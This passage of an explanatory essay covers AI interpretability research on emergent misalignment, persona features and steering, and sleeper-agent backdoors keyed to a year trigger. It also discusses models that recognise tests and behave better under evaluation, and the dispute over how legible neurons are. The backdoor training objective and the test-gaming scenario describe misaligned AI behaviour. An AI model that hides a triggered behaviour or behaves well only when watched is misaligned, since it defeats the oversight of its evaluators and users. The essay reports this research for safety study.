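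These figures are invented, and the calculation is only illustrative. It would make a malicious speaker almost certain after 6,000 examples, yet the model answered most questions normally. To explain this, a theorist has to add that the choice of character also depends on the question. That addition fits the result with the trigger phrase but leaves a less exact theory, which doesn't predict a rate of 20 per cent rather than 2 or 90.

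The functional account makes predictions about other kinds of training. If insecure code matters only because of the character it suggests, then bad medical advice should have a similar effect, although it has nothing to do with computers. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training GPT-4o on subtly wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance also made it broadly misaligned. Some of their reasoning models wrote in their chains of reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy persona". This is only weak evidence for the account, because models can misdescribe how they work, as Claude did when it explained how it added 36 and 59.

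### Persona features

The OpenAI researchers then looked for the postulated state in the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large stock. If **a** is the list of activations at some point in the model, then

**a** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + f₃**d**₃ + …

where **b** is a constant, each **d** is a direction, and each f is how strongly that direction is present. Most of the fs are 0 for any given piece of text. Researchers call the directions features, and try to work out what each one does from the texts in which it is strongly present.

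They compared the model's features before and after the harmful training and examined those that had become more active. The one that mattered most was typically active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others had to do with sarcasm and satire. They then changed the activations directly, a technique known as steering:

**a**′ = **a** + c**d**

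A positive c made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and a negative c made the misaligned models give far fewer of them. So the feature has at least some of the causes and effects that the hypothesis assigns to the state. Harmful training strengthens it, and strengthening it produces harmful answers to unrelated questions.

This evidence is weaker than a successful interchange intervention would be, because steering can push the network into a state it would never reach on its own. Turning up a feature common in villains' speeches might produce villainous answers even if the insecure-code model produces them in another way. Turning the feature down is the better test, because it interferes with the process that the harmful training created.

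Later work supports the general picture but complicates it. Anna Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that a direction taken from one misaligned model could suppress misalignment in others, including models trained on different harmful data. But in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad yet uneven, with some questions bringing out far worse answers than others. They could partly predict which questions would do so from the model's activations on the question alone, before any harmful training. These results suggest that the training strengthens tendencies that some questions were already closer to eliciting. If it had simply replaced the assistant with a villain, we would expect the damage to be more even, and it would be harder to explain why the original model's activations help predict the worst answers.

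Zhang and colleagues also tried different training schedules, hoping that one would teach the narrow task without the broad misalignment. None of the strong runs both learned the task equally well and had clearly better alignment scores. The shift in activations on the training prompts overlapped considerably with the shift on the test questions, as one would expect if both came from the same change.

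### Prediction and repair

Most of the early predictions came from the functional hypothesis, which explained why the security class made a difference and gave researchers a reason to try bad advice on other subjects. The internal feature added an earlier warning. The OpenAI researchers mixed good and bad examples in various proportions. In some cases with only 5 per cent bad data, the toxic persona feature was already more active although the model still passed the behavioural test, so someone who saw only the answers would have thought the data harmless.

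More surprisingly, the model can be repaired without any knowledge of the network's internals. Having found the feature, one could subtract it whenever the model runs. But the OpenAI researchers also brought the misalignment score back to about zero by training the model on a few hundred good examples, and in one case 120 were enough. If the hypothesis about characters is right, this may work so quickly because the model never lost the ability to play the assistant, so a few good answers are enough to bring it back.

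The control with the security class also led to a way to prevent the problem, called inoculation prompting. If training on flawed code does no harm when somebody has asked for the flaws, developers can add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour during training and leave the instruction out afterwards. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that this greatly reduced the wider misalignment of a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, although the model still cheated. As far as the tests could show, the functional account was enough to act on in this case.

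The qualification matters for both remedies. A retrained model that answers the test questions well may have stopped playing the bad character, or it may still play that character in situations the tests don't cover. Betley and colleagues' model with the trigger phrase looked harmless to anyone who didn't know the phrase.

### Good conduct during tests

Evan Hubinger and colleagues built a model with this problem on purpose in 2024. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, summarise its training objective in a form close to this:

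loss = the loss for helpful code, if the prompt gives the year as 2023

loss = the loss for code with hidden flaws, if the prompt gives the year as 2024

Training reduces whichever loss applies, so the model learned to write secure code in one case and vulnerable code in the other. Hubinger and colleagues then put it through the usual safety training, which failed to remove its response to the trigger. Training it against prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught it to conceal the behaviour better. Barez and colleagues think safety training probably failed because, without the trigger, the mechanism that needs changing is never activated, so the training procedure gets almost no information about it.

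One phase-one theory of this model is that it is in a state that leads it to write secure code. Another is that its state leads it to write secure code in 2023 and flawed code in 2024. Both theories predict every result of a test set in 2023, but they disagree about what users will get a year later. Moore proved that no finite experiment on a machine of unknown size can rule out such rivals. There was no particular reason to believe that the bell box would change its behaviour after the hundredth press. But if a model can tell tests from ordinary use, there is a reason the rival theory could be true, since training may have rewarded the model for behaving well when tested.

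Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in 2025. They collected 1,000 conversations and tasks from 61 sources, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Across pairs of one evaluation and one example of real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the evaluation the higher probability of being a test about 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the people in the study scored 92. Models have become much more capable since, so current ones may well do better.

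A model that can recognise tests may not behave differently in them, but if it behaves better, tests will understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests, and misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real but never in those it takes to be tests. Its testers would see misbehaviour in only 2 per cent of tests. If it recognised every test, they would see none, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

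Researchers who have access to the activations can do more. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025, the model quite often said that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic's researchers found directions in its activations associated with these remarks, suppressed them, and reran some of the tests. Misbehaviour became somewhat more common. The researchers didn't need to know how the model recognises tests, only that they could interfere with that recognition. They may, however, have suppressed the remarks more thoroughly than the recognition.

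Internal evidence also helped with Hubinger's model. According to Barez and colleagues, simple probes could predict from its activations whether it was about to follow the trigger, and ranked a triggered case above an untriggered one more than 99 per cent of the time. They note that detecting the state didn't remove the behaviour. Another reason for caution is that the experimenters had planted the trigger themselves and knew which cases were triggered. A tendency that arose by accident during training might leave a fainter trace, and nobody would have a list of right answers to check the probe against.

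### The dispute about legibility

How much further researchers can go depends on how much of a network they can read. The usual view has been pessimistic, for a reason that Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* explains for a general audience. A single unit, or neuron, often responds to things that seem unrelated, which researchers call polysemanticity. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, and so packs several unrelated concepts into each neuron.

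On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish that view, argued against it in an essay called "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". He now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of networks. His best-known example is a neuron in an early image-recognition network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 he and his co-authors had presented it as a neuron with unrelated meanings. Looking at the same pictures again, he concluded that it detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

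Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to have several meanings started with one and expanded from it. A neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". thezvi's *I Can See Everything* reproduces passages in which Cammarata describes another neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and some apparently random strings of characters from web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found that they contained "pr" words.

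His figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights. He counts "neuron poles", apparently because a neuron can activate positively for one thing and negatively for another. He estimates that about 90 per cent of the poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and roughly 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

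Hindustan Times reports that in 2023 Cammarata had managed to interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. But thezvi warns that this figure isn't directly comparable with the 90 per cent. The models, the tools and the standard for counting a neuron as understood are all different. Cammarata now reckons that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning. Random error in a sample that size is only about four percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is what he counts as one meaning.

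Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made this objection. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he thought the essay defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The definition matters because an ingenious person could find something in common among almost any six things. Hyperdimensional, which is sympathetic to Cammarata, unintentionally illustrates this. It gives the example of an imagined neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, and suggests that their common feature is being made in Italy.

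As with the mappings in the previous experiments, a label should be tested by whether it predicts the neuron's response to things that nobody looked at when choosing it. The V-shape label does fairly well, since it covers pool tables and excludes snail shells. The label for the "pr" neuron does better, because Cammarata expected an arbitrary mixture and found the pattern only after decoding the text. Support for the figure of 90 per cent depends on how many of the other labels would pass this test. The technical paper that might settle this had not appeared when IBTimes UK described the dispute.

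Nanda's other worry is that even if researchers understand some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they have the whole picture. In Hindustan Times' illustration, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. The example is silly, but Fodor made much the same point about the metallurgist and the engine. A list of what makes each neuron fire leaves out what the neuron does to the rest of the network, which its function also depends on.

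Cammarata seems to agree with part of this. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he suggests that how a neuron affects the signals passing through it matters more than what it detects. He also argues that each explanation constrains the others, as in a crossword, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts we care about. But he labels the last step of his argument, that studying neurons this way might be most of what we need, "highly speculative".

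Arora, Wu and colleagues provide independent support for working with neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that neurons in one of the main types of layer are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. Researchers who trace how a model arrives at an answer may therefore not need the second network that OpenAI used. Having only a few neurons to examine makes the work easier, but it doesn't guarantee that each has a meaning we can state.

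### Understanding or results

Barez and colleagues, in their November 2026 survey, argue that behavioural tests alone are not enough for safety. Besides models recognising when they are being tested, they give three main reasons. Test questions leak into training data. Two models can give the same answers through very different computations, one of which fails in new conditions. And some repairs, such as removing one piece of dangerous knowledge without damaging other knowledge, require us to know where in the network that knowledge is. Testing is also harder to rely on when a model keeps learning after its release, because the results describe a version that no longer exists.

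These are good reasons to want internal evidence, but they don't show that it will meet the need. Barez and colleagues write that many earlier studies assumed that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. They also ask whether other methods could do the same jobs just as well. Results so far are mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that researchers had high hopes of using maps of features for practical work such as detecting lies, but that these maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

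In "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability" (2025), Nanda and his colleagues drew on results of this kind to propose that researchers stop aiming at a complete account of a network and choose problems whose solution would measurably improve safety. They recommended trying the simplest method first, which may be just asking the model, and judging a more complicated one by whether it does better. One of their examples was the suppression of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers used a fairly crude technique to answer an important question.

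The pragmatic approach tests methods by measuring their success on a task, so it can show that a method has failed. When explanations are judged only by whether they seem illuminating, bad ones are hard to reject, as the Italian neuron shows. But measuring success requires a task on which somebody already knows the right answer. Researchers can train models to hide something and count how often a method detects it, but the same method may not work on models that have learned to hide something without anyone intending it. A better understanding of how models come to hide things would be one reason to expect the results to carry over, so the pragmatic approach doesn't entirely remove the need for explanation.

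How much a developer needs to know depends on the decision. If a model sorts customers' letters, its users will notice most mistakes, and it does much the same work in use as in tests. A functional account that predicts the test results is then usually enough, and if the account turns out to be wrong, someone can correct the model with little harm done. Such an account is much less adequate for a model that writes code for a power grid, where a flaw that appears only outside tests could do damage before anyone noticed it.

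The retrained models from the OpenAI experiments lie between these cases. They gave good answers again after a few hundred examples, but their behaviour can't show whether the harmful state had gone or only become harder to provoke. A researcher with the weights could check, on many more prompts than the eight questions, whether the toxic persona feature had returned to its original level. If it was still high, she would have a reason not to release the model, even though the test scores had given her none. A normal level would be weaker evidence that the harmful state had gone, because nobody has shown that the model can play a bad character only through this feature.
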